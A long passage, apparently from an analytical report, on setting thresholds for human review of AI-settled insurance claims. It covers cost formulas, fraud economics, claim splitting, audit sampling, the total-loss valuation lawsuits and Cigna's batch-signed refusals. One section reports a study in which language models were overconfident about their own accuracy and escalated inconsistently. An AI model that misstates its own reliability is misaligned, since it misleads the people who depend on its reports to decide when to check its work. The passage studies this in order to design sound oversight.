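The error rate and the share lost must use the same definition of an error. By the strict standard of *InsClaimBench*, the best model got the decision or the sum wrong in about 27% of cases. Using 27% in the formula, with everything else unchanged, gives a threshold of about $930. But that standard counts a payment that is wrong by a few dollars as an error, and such an error costs far less than 40% of the sum.

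The company can avoid this problem by measuring p × s directly. It takes a random sample of claims that the system has decided, has experienced people decide them again, adds up the money lost and divides by the total paid. If it often recovers overpayments, it should subtract what it gets back. It rarely recovers anything after the claimant signs a release, so claims that end in a release have a higher s and should have a lower threshold.

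If experts find 20 mistakes in 400 sampled claims, the true error rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 3% to 7%, which puts the threshold between about $3,500 and $8,700. Setting the threshold moderately too high or too low costs little. If the right threshold is $5,000 and the insurer sets it at $8,000, the worst result is skipping a $60 review that would have saved $96. A round number within the range is good enough, and estimating p to another decimal place isn't worth the expense.

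### Letting the system's confidence decide

The formula uses one error rate for all claims, but a system may be almost certain to get one $5,000 claim right and do little better than guessing on another. If the system could accurately estimate its chance of error on each claim, the insurer could escalate only the claims where that chance is high.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out the rule for this. A system should pass a decision to a person when its chance of being right is below

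1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error).

They assume that the person always gets the answer right. To allow for a handler who misses some errors, the insurer can replace the cost of an error with the part of it that he would save, which is s × d × A. For a $5,000 claim that is $1,200, so the system should be at least 95% confident before it pays alone. This is the first threshold again, since 95% confidence means a 5% chance of error. For other sums the required confidence is different:

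| Sum | Confidence the system needs to settle alone |
|---|---|
| $250 | None, since a review never pays |
| $500 | 50% |
| $2,000 | 87.5% |
| $5,000 | 95% |
| $20,200 | 98.8% |
| $100,000 | 99.75% |

This looks better than a fixed limit. The system could pay a simple $20,000 invoice in minutes and send a muddled $900 claim to a handler. The approach works only if the system's confidence figures are accurate and it acts on them, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found serious problems with both.

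The researchers tested eight language models from four families on five kinds of decision that people had already made. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would prefer, and whom a self-driving car should save in an accident. The researchers treated the last task as a side check and left it out of their main results. None of the tasks involved insurance.

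Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In the main test, the researchers also told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases. They varied that accuracy to estimate the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

These thresholds ranged from 53% to above 100%. A figure above 100% means the researchers estimated that the model would escalate more than half its decisions even if it were always right. A model's size and family did not predict its threshold. GPT-5-mini had a threshold of 53% and the smaller GPT-5-nano had one of 91%, so an insurer that swapped one for the other could abruptly change its handlers' workload even if the claims stayed the same.

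The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments.

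Errors like these would cancel out in a claims department's monthly report but would still affect individual payments. Suppose a system reports 95% confidence on a type of $5,000 claim that it gets right 85% of the time. The insurer lets the system pay these claims without review, which avoids a $60 review on each claim but gives up the $180 that the review would be expected to save.

A fixed limit caps the insurer's loss on any one claim, however overconfident the system is. Below the limit, an insurer could still use the system's confidence to send doubtful small claims to a handler, once it has compared that confidence with the system's results for each type of claim. Using confidence to let the system settle large claims alone requires far more evidence. To be reasonably sure that a system makes fewer than one mistake in 400 (the 99.75% in the table), an insurer would need about 1,200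 reviewed claims without an error, and few insurers have that many similar claims of $100,000.

### Teaching a model to weigh the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried to correct the models' behaviour. They told two of them that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold, and measured how often each chose the better action by that standard. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, this instruction raised the score only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it reason at length before answering did not help on its own, but combining the two raised the score to 78.8%. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both.

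Results were much better after the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of a mistake and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in almost every test, including those on film preferences, which were not in its training.

But when the researchers removed the accuracy figure, the score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. With errors four times as costly as escalation, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to use an error rate it was given, but not to estimate its own. An insurer would therefore still have to measure the error rate for each type of claim. A line of ordinary code can then do the multiplication more cheaply than a language model.

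The eight models are not the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may judge themselves more accurately. The tasks were simple choices between two answers, while a claims system must decide an amount. An insurer cannot assume that either difference helps it, so it has to run the same kind of test on its own system and claims.

### Claimants who know the limit

The error rate depends on claimants as well as the software, because some wrong payments come from false claims, and people can change what they claim when they learn where the limit is. If an insurer pays every claim under $5,000 without checking it, someone who has lost $3,000 has a reason to claim $4,900.

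Economists worked on this problem long before insurers had AI. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asked what contract two people would choose if only one of them knew the size of a loss and the other had to pay to find out, a situation called "costly state verification." Under his assumptions, the best contract sets a threshold, and the insurer checks only losses above it.

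Townsend's contract resembles the rule that most insurers use, but it pays nothing for a loss below the threshold for checking, so the insurer checks every claim it pays. Townsend was explaining why policies have deductibles. If the insurer does not check, the payment cannot depend on what the policyholder reports, because she would report whatever paid best. Every unchecked loss must therefore bring the same payment, which is zero in his insurance example.

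This theory therefore gives less support than an insurer might expect for paying small claims in full without checking them. The insurer could follow the theory more closely by paying a fixed sum. For example, after confirming that a storm had cut the power for more than 12 hours, it might pay every customer on that street $150 for spoiled food, whatever they said was in the fridge. Customers would then gain nothing by inventing losses. The drawback is that a family with a full freezer would get too little and one with an empty fridge would get too much. Mahlow and Wagner report that insurers do use lump sums, and that these shorten the time a claim takes.

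Townsend also weakened his own case for a fixed threshold with an example in the same paper, in which the insurer randomly checks only some of the claims that the threshold would send for review. The chance of a check still deters false claims, and the insurer spends less on checking. He called this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme", in which a claim's size alone determines whether the insurer checks it. Later economists extended the argument and found that rewarding people whom a random check finds truthful is often worthwhile.

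How often the insurer must check claims depends on what a liar stands to lose. Suppose the shoe shop's owner has an honest claim for $1,500 and could add $800 to it. Many policies allow the insurer to refuse the whole claim if part of it is fraudulent, so she would risk $1,500 to gain $800. A purely selfish owner would be honest if the insurer checked at least 35% of such claims. If she would also lose her policy and pay $6,000 more for insurance over the next few years, checking about 10% would be enough. Most people would not lie anyway, so they need less deterrence than this.

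An insurer can combine a threshold with random checks. Fagart and Picard (1999) found in *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing* that, under one common assumption about people's attitude to risk, the best contract with random checks still pays only when the damage exceeds a threshold. It also pays a little less on unchecked claims, though this difference disappears for very large losses. If people worry less about a given loss as they get richer, the best contract may pay something on small claims too. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) derived a cutoff combined with targeted random checks for someone who can check only a fixed number of people. According to Picard's (2025) survey, *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, an insurer can also make its checks depend on signs of fraud.

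These models are about people who respond to the risk of being caught. A claims system will misread exclusions just as often whether or not someone might check its work. Deterrence is therefore a reason to check claimants and staff at random, but it does not reduce software errors. Townsend's model also assumes that a check always reveals the truth, which would make d 100% in the threshold formula.

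### When reviewers are busy

The formula sets no limit on the number of $60 reviews, but an insurer has only so many handlers on any given day. Huynh, Landriault and colleagues (2015) added this kind of limit to a standard model of an insurer's finances in *On a risk model with claim investigation*. Huynh (2018) gives the details in *Applications of claim investigation in insurance surplus and claims models*. Premiums come in steadily, claims arrive at random, and the insurer has one investigator. The insurer may send her the next claim when she is free, and it pays all other claims in full while she is busy. In the main examples, the investigator finds that 15% of the claims she investigates are fraudulent, and the insurer pays nothing on those.

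Huynh's condition for the investigator to be worth her cost is the threshold formula in another form. The insurer's cost per investigation, including the time she waits for a suitable claim, must be less than the chance of fraud times the average claim. Here s and d are both 100%, because the insurer owes nothing on a fraudulent claim and the investigator detects every one. If 15% of claims are fraudulent, a $60 investigation would pay for itself on claims above $400.

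Huynh then compared ways of choosing which claims to investigate, each of which selected 10% of claims on average. She judged them by the probability of ruin, the chance that the insurer's funds ever fall below zero. For an insurer that starts with funds worth about nine average claims, the probability of ruin was 18.7% with no investigations, 15.8% when it chose claims at random, and 14.6% when the chance of selection depended entirely on the size of the claim. These figures ignore the investigator's salary.

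This supports considering the size of a claim, but the gain over random choice was modest. In Huynh's best strategy, the chance of investigation rises gradually with claim size, and she did not test a sharp cutoff.

A company short of reviewers can raise its threshold until they can keep up, but it may then miss reviews that would save more than they cost. Suppose the formula gives $5,000, but the insurer sets the limit at $7,500 because its handlers cannot manage more reviews. If reviews save 1.2 cents per dollar of settlement, the insurer skips some that would save up to $90 each. If another handler could do them for $60 each, it should hire one.

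### Larger claims and larger errors

Large claims are often more complicated, so the system may get more of them wrong. Suppose its error rate is 2% plus one percentage point for every $1,000 in the claim, at least up to about $20,000. If the average claim is $1,000, the insurer will measure an average error rate of 3%, and the formula will give a threshold of about $8,300. But the system gets 10% of $8,000 claims wrong, and reviews start to pay for themselves at about $4,100. Using an average taken mostly from small claims has roughly doubled the threshold. The insurer should instead measure errors among claims near the threshold it is considering.

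Some errors do not grow with the claim. If the system fails to subtract a $1,000 deductible, the insurer loses $1,000 whether the claim is for $3,000 or $30,000. If the system makes this mistake on 5% of claims and a handler catches 60% of them, a review saves $30 on average. A $60 review would therefore cost more than it saves at any claim size, so no threshold is right for this error. An automatic check of the deductible costs only a few cents and is worth running on every claim. The formula also misses the combined loss when a single misreading affects thousands of small claims, because it assesses each claim separately.

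### Losses the company cannot bear

The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000. That is roughly right for a company with billions of dollars. A small firm that pays its own claims may have to close if it loses $1 million, so it should pay more than $10,000 to avoid the risk.

One common way to value risk assumes that losing half one's money is as bad as doubling it is good. Under this assumption, a firm with $10 million would lower the $150,000 threshold for senior review by less than $1,000, while a firm with only $200,000 to spare would lower it to about $130,000. Caution about large losses therefore lowers the threshold only slightly unless a single mistake could take a large share of the firm's money. In that case, the largest claims justify a third opinion or reinsurance as well as a lower threshold.

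An insurer that counts only its own losses when calculating the threshold will undervalue reviews of its largest claims, because the reinsurer bears some or all of any overpayment above the retention.

### Losses that fall on the claimant

The first calculation treated every error as a loss to the insurer. Suppose instead that half the system's errors overpay by 40% of the sum and half underpay by the same amount. When the handler corrects an underpayment, the insurer pays more. If the insurer considers only its own spending, the corrections cancel out, a review saves nothing, and no threshold justifies one. If it counts only overpayments, the relevant error rate is 2.5% and the threshold is $10,000. If it gives the claimant's losses the same weight as its own, the threshold returns to $5,000.

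For underpayments, A has to be the amount claimed. If it were the amount offered, a very low offer on a valid $6,000 claim would fall below the limit and no handler would see it.

Underpayment can also cause harm that has little to do with the size of the claim, such as missed rent or weeks of letters and phone calls. If each underpayment causes $2,000 of this harm, 2.5% of claims are underpaid, and a handler catches 60% of those, a review prevents $30 of harm on average. The money at stake then has to justify only the other $30 of the review's cost, so the threshold drops to $2,500. If the harm is $4,000, every claim deserves a review. Nobody can measure this harm precisely, but leaving it out of the calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero.

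The result is clearer for refusals. Suppose 10% of the claims the system would refuse are valid, and each wrong refusal causes $2,000 of hardship on top of the lost money. A handler who catches 60% of these errors prevents an average of $120 of hardship per review, twice the cost of the handler's time, even without counting the sum claimed. The formula therefore supports human review of refusals of any size, which some laws require.

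Delay also does harm, but it can appear as a benefit in an insurer's accounts. In Huynh's model, when fraud was uncommon and the insurer had no initial funds, making the average investigation ten times as long lowered the chance of ruin from 85.5% to 84.8%, because the insurer held the money longer. She points out that competition discourages insurers from delaying on purpose. An insurer that includes the claimant's wait in c will also be less tempted to delay.

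### When to recalculate

Inflation should raise the threshold only when it raises the cost of a review, though companies often raise their limits with inflation in general. If the cost of a review goes up by 4% a year, a $60 review costs $73 after five years, and the threshold should rise from $5,000 to about $6,100. Higher repair prices do not change the threshold. If they turn a $4,000 claim into a $5,200 one, the claim should now go to a handler because more money is at stake. The insurer will need more handlers, but if it raises the limit to reduce their work, it will miss reviews that would have saved more than they cost.

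A new model can change the threshold much more. If it halves the error rate to 2.5%, the threshold doubles to $10,000. If the remaining errors are also harder to spot, and the handler catches only 30% of them, the threshold doubles again to $20,000. The insurer cannot know either rate on the day it installs the model, so it should keep the old limit until it has reviewed a fresh sample, even if the supplier reports better test scores. It should do the same after a change to the system's instructions.

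Recalculating the threshold once a year is probably often enough, unless the insurer changes its policy wording, starts accepting a new kind of claim or brings in temporary reviewers after a storm. It should also recalculate if claims just under the threshold suddenly become common, such as $4,900 claims when the threshold is $5,000. People have probably learned where the threshold is, and the old error rate no longer holds for those claims.

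## Catching errors below the threshold

Suppose an insurer's system settles 200,000 claims a year, worth $400 each on average, and underpays every one by 5%. Claimants lose $4 million a year in total, but the average claimant is short by only $20, which few people would notice. No handler reviews these claims, because they are all far below the $5,000 threshold. Lowering the threshold to include them would be a poor remedy, because checking every claim at $60 each would cost $12 million, three times the amount underpaid. The insurer can find this kind of error much more cheaply by looking at many claims together.

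### The deduction on written-off cars

American drivers have filed lawsuits accusing several large insurers of underpaying them in this way. When a car is not worth repairing, the insurer writes it off and usually owes the owner its "actual cash value", roughly what the car would have sold for just before the accident. Many insurers get that figure from outside software. The programs in these lawsuits search databases and apply standard adjustments, so they are simpler than current AI, but a newer system could repeat a wrong assumption just as consistently.

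In May 2019 Jessica Clippinger of Tennessee had an accident that destroyed her 2017 Dodge minivan. *Clippinger v. State Farm Auto. Ins. Co* (Murphy, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, explains how State Farm valued it. An estimator inspected the van and entered its details into a database run by Audatex. The software found four similar vans advertised at $15,800 to $18,803. It took about 5% off each price, or between $790 and $940, on the assumption that buyers usually negotiate a lower price with dealers. It then adjusted for mileage and features and averaged the results, which gave $14,490. Clippinger accepted that sum but later sued over the 5% deduction.

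The deduction was larger in Arkansas. State Farm valued Rose Chadwick's car at $4,121 after Audatex took about 9% off each comparable car, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Without the deduction, the valuation would have been roughly $400 higher, a large difference for Chadwick, whose net payment was only $1,383. Progressive used software from another supplier, Mitchell, which made a similar "projected sold adjustment". Insurance Business' *Progressive escapes class action over total-loss vehicle valuation method* reports that this adjustment took $695 to $818 off the comparable cars for one Illinois customer and $488 to $549 for another.

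Whether the deduction is an error depends on how people buy used cars. State Farm says buyers usually pay less than the advertised price, so using that price would overvalue the wrecked car. Clippinger says online comparison has pushed dealers to advertise the price they will accept, and that the data behind the deduction were biased. Some evidence in her case suggests that Audatex sometimes applied the deduction even to the prices of dealers who do not haggle.

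Pechman (2021), in *Ngethpharat v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*, describes how State Farm used both software and human handlers for these claims in Washington State. Handlers checked each report for the car's condition, equipment, mileage and options, then discussed the value with the customer. They used these reports more than 99% of the time and needed a manager's approval to use anything else. A handler therefore needed approval to avoid the deduction, but not to apply it.

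State Farm offered Anysa Ngethpharat $13,378. After she objected through a lawyer, it obtained quotes from two dealers and paid her $13,948. She and 455 others escalated their valuations, while more than 58,000 customers received the sum in the original report. In a survey by State Farm's expert, 82% of the 427 people who replied said they were satisfied with their settlement. The survey had no question about whether they knew of the deduction, and State Farm sent customers the valuation report only on request.

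### Rulings and settlements

Most of the court rulings concern whether drivers can sue as a class. In April 2026 the appeals court in Clippinger's case voted 10 to 7 to undo a class covering 90,000 cars. Her policy promised to pay what the car was worth and did not forbid the deduction. A customer could therefore win only by proving that State Farm had paid less than her car was worth, and a jury would have to value every car separately. Murphy points out that a report might overvalue a car for some other reason, and the deduction could then bring the payment closer to what the car was worth.

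Clippinger's van shows how uncertain these values are. Three appraisers put it at $14,432, $17,757 and $18,476, and State Farm eventually had to pay her about $4,000 more. The 5% deduction explains less than a quarter of that $4,000, so her case is weak evidence about whether the deduction was wrong.

The seven dissenting judges replied that the deduction only ever lowers a valuation. State Farm had already valued each car, and Clippinger accepted every other step, so a court could add the deduction back. An Arkansas jury did this in June 2025, when it found that State Farm had broken its contract with Chadwick and every other member of her class.

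Five other federal appeals courts have ruled against classes in similar cases. One of them, the Fourth Circuit, decertified a South Carolina class in 2025 despite a dissent, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Appeals Court Decertifies SC Class Action on Undervalued Totaled Vehicles* (2025). A New Jersey judge refused to certify a class against GEICO over a different adjustment, for the car's condition, but let one driver pursue her own claim over her $16,572.47 payment, according to Simpson (2026), in *GEICO Avoids Class Action Over Totaled Vehicle Payouts in New Jersey*.

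Courts in Ohio have ruled both ways on class actions over how insurers value vehicles. A state appeals court upheld certification of a class against Progressive in July 2025 (Sellers, *Class action challenges Progressive over total-loss vehicle pricing*), and the company sought review by the state's Supreme Court. A federal judge in Ohio refused to certify a class against State Farm in September 2026 (Ferguson, 2026, *Ohio Court Rejects Class Bid In State Farm Vehicle Value Row*).

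Washington's insurance rules list the deductions an insurer may make, and the trial court held that the list does not include a deduction for negotiation. In *Jama v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.*, Rakoff (2024) therefore let a class proceed over that deduction, since adding it back would give each person's loss. He refused a class over deductions for a car's condition because the rules allow those if they are appropriate, and someone would have to work out the appropriate amount for each car.

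In July 2025 the Washington court ordered State Farm to pay $54.6 million across two class actions, according to Law360's *Ngethpharat v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company*. The customers later asked the court to triple an award that Law360 reports as $38.3 million, though Law360 does not explain why the two figures differ. *State Farm Spared Treble Damages In Policyholders' $38M Win* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that the judge refused in September 2026 because that award had already compensated the customers in full.

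State Farm agreed to pay $15.6 million in the Arkansas case, while denying the allegations. Insurance Journal's *State Farm Agrees to $15M Settlement for Underpaid Vehicle Claims* (2026) says the settlement covers claims from November 2016 to October 2021, when the company stopped using Audatex. Customers can recover 68% of the deduction, or $489 on average, according to FenderBender's *State Farm Agrees to $15.5 Million Settlement for Undervaluing Totaled Vehicles*. That implies an average deduction of about $720. The court had set a final approval hearing for 15 July 2026. In Colorado, Progressive agreed to a $15.24 million settlement over written-off cars (Aljets, 2026, *Progressive agrees to settle Colorado total loss class action lawsuit*).

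So the same kind of deduction can cost an insurer tens of millions of dollars in one state and almost nothing in another, where each driver would have to sue alone over a few hundred dollars. An insurer that relies on lawsuits to reveal its errors may not learn of them for years, if at all.

### Claims that fit under the limit

Errors can also go unnoticed when someone splits a large claim into parts that each fall below the threshold. A claimant who knows that the system pays claims up to $5,000 can turn a $9,000 loss into two claims of $4,500, one for the floor and one for the stock. A repairer can send a separate invoice for each room, and a handler can split a claim to avoid asking a supervisor. Some splitting is innocent, since bills for one burst pipe may arrive weeks apart, but a system that checks each bill separately will miss the combined total either way.

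There are few published figures on claims that cluster just below an insurer's limit. Sedgwick's account of examiners who settled many claims for $24,999 is an anecdote. Economists have measured the same behaviour elsewhere. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that an unusually large number of Spanish firms reported revenue just under €6 million, the level above which the tax authority monitored firms more closely. Palguta and Pertold (2017) found in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* that Czech public contracts bunched just below the sums at which officials lost some freedom to choose the bidders.

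The Spanish firms resemble claimants, who choose the figure they report, and the Czech officials resemble handlers, who influence the figure they approve. The effect is probably not the same size in insurance, because most people make a claim only once in several years and don't know the limit. Repairers and handlers deal with hundreds of claims and can learn it, so an insurer should look for clusters of claims just below the limit by repairer and by handler as well as overall.

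Suppose an insurer with a $5,000 threshold counts 60 claims between $4,000 and $4,499, 110 between $4,500 and $4,999, and 30 between $5,000 and $5,499. If claims became steadily rarer as they got larger, the middle group would contain about 45. To look for the cause, the insurer can compare the sums claimed with the sums paid. If the claimed sums cluster just below the threshold, claimants or repairers are probably trying to stay under it. If only the payments do, the cause is more likely to be the insurer's own staff or system. A policy limit or a popular product's price can also produce a cluster, but that cluster will stay where it is when the insurer moves its threshold.

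### Adding up the payments

The first defence against splitting is to apply the threshold to the running total on each claim, as BriteCore's software does with limits on reserves. A total for each claimant over, say, twelve months catches someone who files four separate claims for $1,900. A total for each event catches one loss spread over several people or policies, such as the burst pipe that damaged both the shoe shop and the tailor's cloth. Adding up payments by bank account also helps, because a dishonest repairer may appear on the files of fifty honest customers.

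These totals need separate limits. A storm may produce $3 million of honest claims in a night, so an event limit of $5,000 would send almost all of them to handlers. A family may also have an unlucky year. When a total crosses its limit, the insurer should therefore review the claims but not treat the crossing as evidence of fraud.

The insurer should also cap the total that the system may pay in a day. If the system normally pays 300 claims a day averaging $400 each, or $120,000 in total, a cap of $200,000 leaves room for a busy day. If an update made the system pay ten times the right amount, it would reach the cap after about 50 claims. Someone must be available to raise the cap after a storm, when many honest claimants need money at once. Ordinary code outside the AI system should enforce the cap so that a fault in the model cannot disable it.

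None of these totals would reveal the 5% underpayment, since underpaying keeps them low. If the error began one day, the daily total would fall by $6,000. But claim sizes typically vary by about $400, so chance alone moves the daily total by about $7,000, and nobody would notice the drop. Over 30 days it would stand out, provided the claims themselves stayed similar. If the error was there from the system's first day, as a standard deduction would be, there would be no drop.

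### Claims for a person, whatever the sum

Some claims should go to a person even if they are for $50. They include claims that involve an injury, a dispute about cover or suspected fraud, and claims that would be refused in full or in part. A claimant's objection to a valuation should count as a dispute too. Vulnerable claimants also need a person, because someone who is bereaved, ill or homeless after a fire may be unable to gather evidence or argue with a low offer.

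The software can identify some of these from a box on the claim form. Vulnerability is harder to identify because people may not describe themselves as vulnerable, and a model that guesses from their messages will miss some. Every claimant therefore needs an easy way to reach a person without giving a reason.

A handler who upholds an objection should also check which other claims have the same problem. State Farm gave Ngethpharat another $570 based on dealer quotes, but the deduction stayed on the other customers' reports. A company that corrects only the claims of people who complain will mostly help those who have the time to complain or a lawyer to do it for them.

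### How many files to sample

To find errors that trigger none of these rules, the insurer can keep reviewing random samples of the system's decisions, as it did to set the threshold. If 2% of decisions are wrong, each randomly chosen file has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that a sample of n files contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

For n = 149 this is just over 95%. Rarer errors require larger samples:

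| Share of decisions that are wrong | Files needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of files to review hardly depends on how many claims the insurer has, as long as the sample is a small part of them. At $60 a file, 149 reviews cost $8,940.

A sample with no errors suggests that the error rate is probably below 2%, which could still mean almost 4,000 wrong decisions out of 200,000. If reviewers find one error in 149 files, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 3.7%. The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice 60%, as the handlers in the threshold example did, they need to review 249 files to have the same chance of finding one.

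An insurer learns little about uncommon types of claim from an overall sample. If 1% of claims are for stolen bicycles, a sample of 149 will probably contain one or two, and the system could be getting half of all stolen-bicycle claims wrong without the insurer noticing. The insurer should sample each important type separately.

A larger sample won't help either if reviewers only check that the system followed the company's procedure. In the car cases, State Farm's procedure included the deduction, so files that applied it would have passed. Reviewers need evidence from outside the system. In those cases, they could have compared the software's estimates with the prices the advertised cars eventually sold for.

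They should also record the size and direction of each difference, because a 5% underpayment is hard to see in one file. Clippinger's three appraisers differed by far more than that. Suppose a reviewer's independent valuations are off by about 20% in either direction, but are right on average. Over 149 files, most of these errors cancel out, and the average is accurate to within about three percentage points. An average underpayment of 5% would then be visible.

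### Refusals and low payments in the sample

Auditors often give large payments a greater chance of selection, since most of the money is there. One common method gives every dollar paid the same chance. It can never select a claim that the system refused, because no dollars were paid. Underpayment also lowers a claim's chance of selection, and larger underpayments lower it more. If the system pays $50 on a valid $1,800 claim, that claim has one thirty-sixth of the chance it would have had if paid in full.

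A random sample of files of all sizes is better but may still include too few refusals. Suppose the system refuses 4% of claims, perhaps because the insurer has not yet sent refusals to handlers, and one refusal in ten is wrong. A sample of 149 decisions would contain about six refusals and have a 45% chance of including at least one wrong refusal. A separate sample of 149 refusals would contain about 15 wrong ones.

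The insurer could separately sample claims paid in full, claims paid in part, and refusals. It should include refusals that a handler approved and claims that people abandoned after being asked for more documents. The records may list an abandoned claim as closed without payment, even though the claimant may have given up.

Reviewing old files can recover money for claimants. In 2024 State Farm reviewed 18,000 Montana claims after a regulator penalised it for unfair settlement practices, and paid claimants another $5.2 million, according to Montana CSI's *Commissioner Downing Announces $5 Million in Additional Payments to Montana Consumers* (2024). That averages about $290 per claim reviewed. The errors involved the cost of being without a car and reductions for a driver's share of the blame, and the regulator did not attribute them to AI.

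### When to stop the system

An insurer should decide in advance which results will make it stop automatic settlement, because a manager who has just seen the savings will be tempted to explain away a bad sample. Suppose the insurer reviews 149 decisions a week and normally finds errors in 2% of them, or about three. If it stops the system whenever a week's sample contains eight or more errors, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every two years. If the true error rate rises to 6%, the insurer has about a two-in-three chance of stopping the system in the first week and a 90% chance of stopping it within two.

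Weekly sampling would cost about $465,000 a year, compared with $107,000 for monthly sampling, which would let a fault go undetected for longer. An insurer could sample weekly for the first few months after a change, then monthly once the results are stable.

Insurers can track the reopening rate, the share of closed claims they have to open again, with almost no effort. A sudden rise is a good reason to stop the system and investigate. A steady rate is weak evidence that settlements are correct, because most people who receive too little never come back, and those who do may take months.

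When the insurer stops automatic settlement, handlers should decide the claims, so it needs enough handlers to keep people from waiting for weeks. If the fault affects only one policy clause or type of claim, the insurer can stop automatic settlement for those claims and leave the rest running. Someone other than the team responsible for the system's savings should decide when to restart it, after a new sample of claims has been checked.

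The insurer should then correct past claims without waiting for people to ask. This is much easier if it has stored each step of the calculation. Audatex's reports listed the negotiation deduction separately, so the Arkansas jury could define the loss as the difference between the valuations with and without it. If an AI system records only a final figure, the insurer may have to revalue every claim to find out whom it owes.

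## Making senior review a real check

Sending a claim to a person helps only if that person examines it. A reviewer can approve a file without opening it, and the company's records will show a human decision either way.

### Cigna's signatures

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that showed a lack of vitamin D. His health plan, which the insurer Cigna managed, refused to pay because the test was not "medically necessary". One of Cigna's medical directors, the doctors it employs to review claims, had signed the refusal letter. She refused roughly 60,000 claims in one month of 2022, according to internal records seen by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

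Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for particular illnesses, and marked mismatches for refusal. Former employees said doctors then signed these refusals in batches without seeing patient records. The system was more than ten years old and much simpler than a language model.

According to the same documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former doctor remembered a faster pace of 50 claims in 10 seconds. The documents do not show how Cigna measured the time, but the number of claims supports the figure. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than 10 seconds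 for each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. Cigna also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. PxDx may well have sped up some payments, but that does not explain how one doctor could have examined 121,000 refusals.

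The cost of review is a better explanation. A refusal normally went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many small bills. PxDx removed most of that cost but kept the doctor's signature. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the system would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Reviewing each one the usual way would have cost more than the refusal saved.

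Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. He then asked for an external review, in which a doctor outside Cigna read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna paid seven months after the test. It had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

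Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they accuse Cigna of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the output of Cigna's PxDx software would find it hard to comply with Maryland law. The regulator was responding to a reporter's description of the software and had not investigated it.

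Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, also wrote to Cigna about PxDx. ProPublica reports that she cited a figure of about 80% for refusals later overturned. Those were refusals to approve treatment in advance, so the figure is weak evidence about PxDx, which refused payment after treatment.

### Why reviewers agree

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, and people often blame it when a reviewer approves a bad decision. If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors had nothing to check the recommendations against, so training them to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless Cigna also gave them the patients' files and time to read them.

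Employers can also discourage disagreement. State Farm's handlers in Washington State needed a manager's approval to depart from the software's valuation, and UnitedHealth's subsidiary reportedly threatened to discipline staff who departed from its program's predictions. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared. In each case, high agreement could reflect trust in the software, pressure from the employer or sound recommendations, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which.

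An insurer can measure automation bias with an experiment on its own staff. Suppose it gives the same property claim to 40 handlers, who work separately. Twenty see only the evidence and value the claim at $20,000 on average. The other twenty first see an AI recommendation of $14,000, which the insurer has deliberately made too low, and their average is $17,000. The wrong figure has moved them half of the way towards it:

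($20,000 − $17,000) / ($20,000 − $14,000) = 50%.

A result of 0% would mean that handlers ignored the recommendation, and 100% would mean that they copied it. Even if individual valuations typically vary by $3,000, a $3,000 gap between the averages of two groups of twenty would rarely arise by chance.

The insurer should repeat the test with correct recommendations, because following good advice is useful. If handlers accept 95% of correct figures and 90% of wrong ones, their review adds very little. If they instead accept only 30% of the wrong ones, they catch most of the errors and disturb few sound decisions. The insurer can also use the test to compare ways of presenting the file, such as showing the AI's figure before or after the evidence.

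### When experienced people disagree

An experienced reviewer may also disagree with the system and be wrong. When three appraisers valued Jessica Clippinger's wrecked minivan, the gap between any two valuations averaged about 16% of the pair's mean. Appraisers in a dispute may lean towards one side, so colleagues in the same department might agree more closely.

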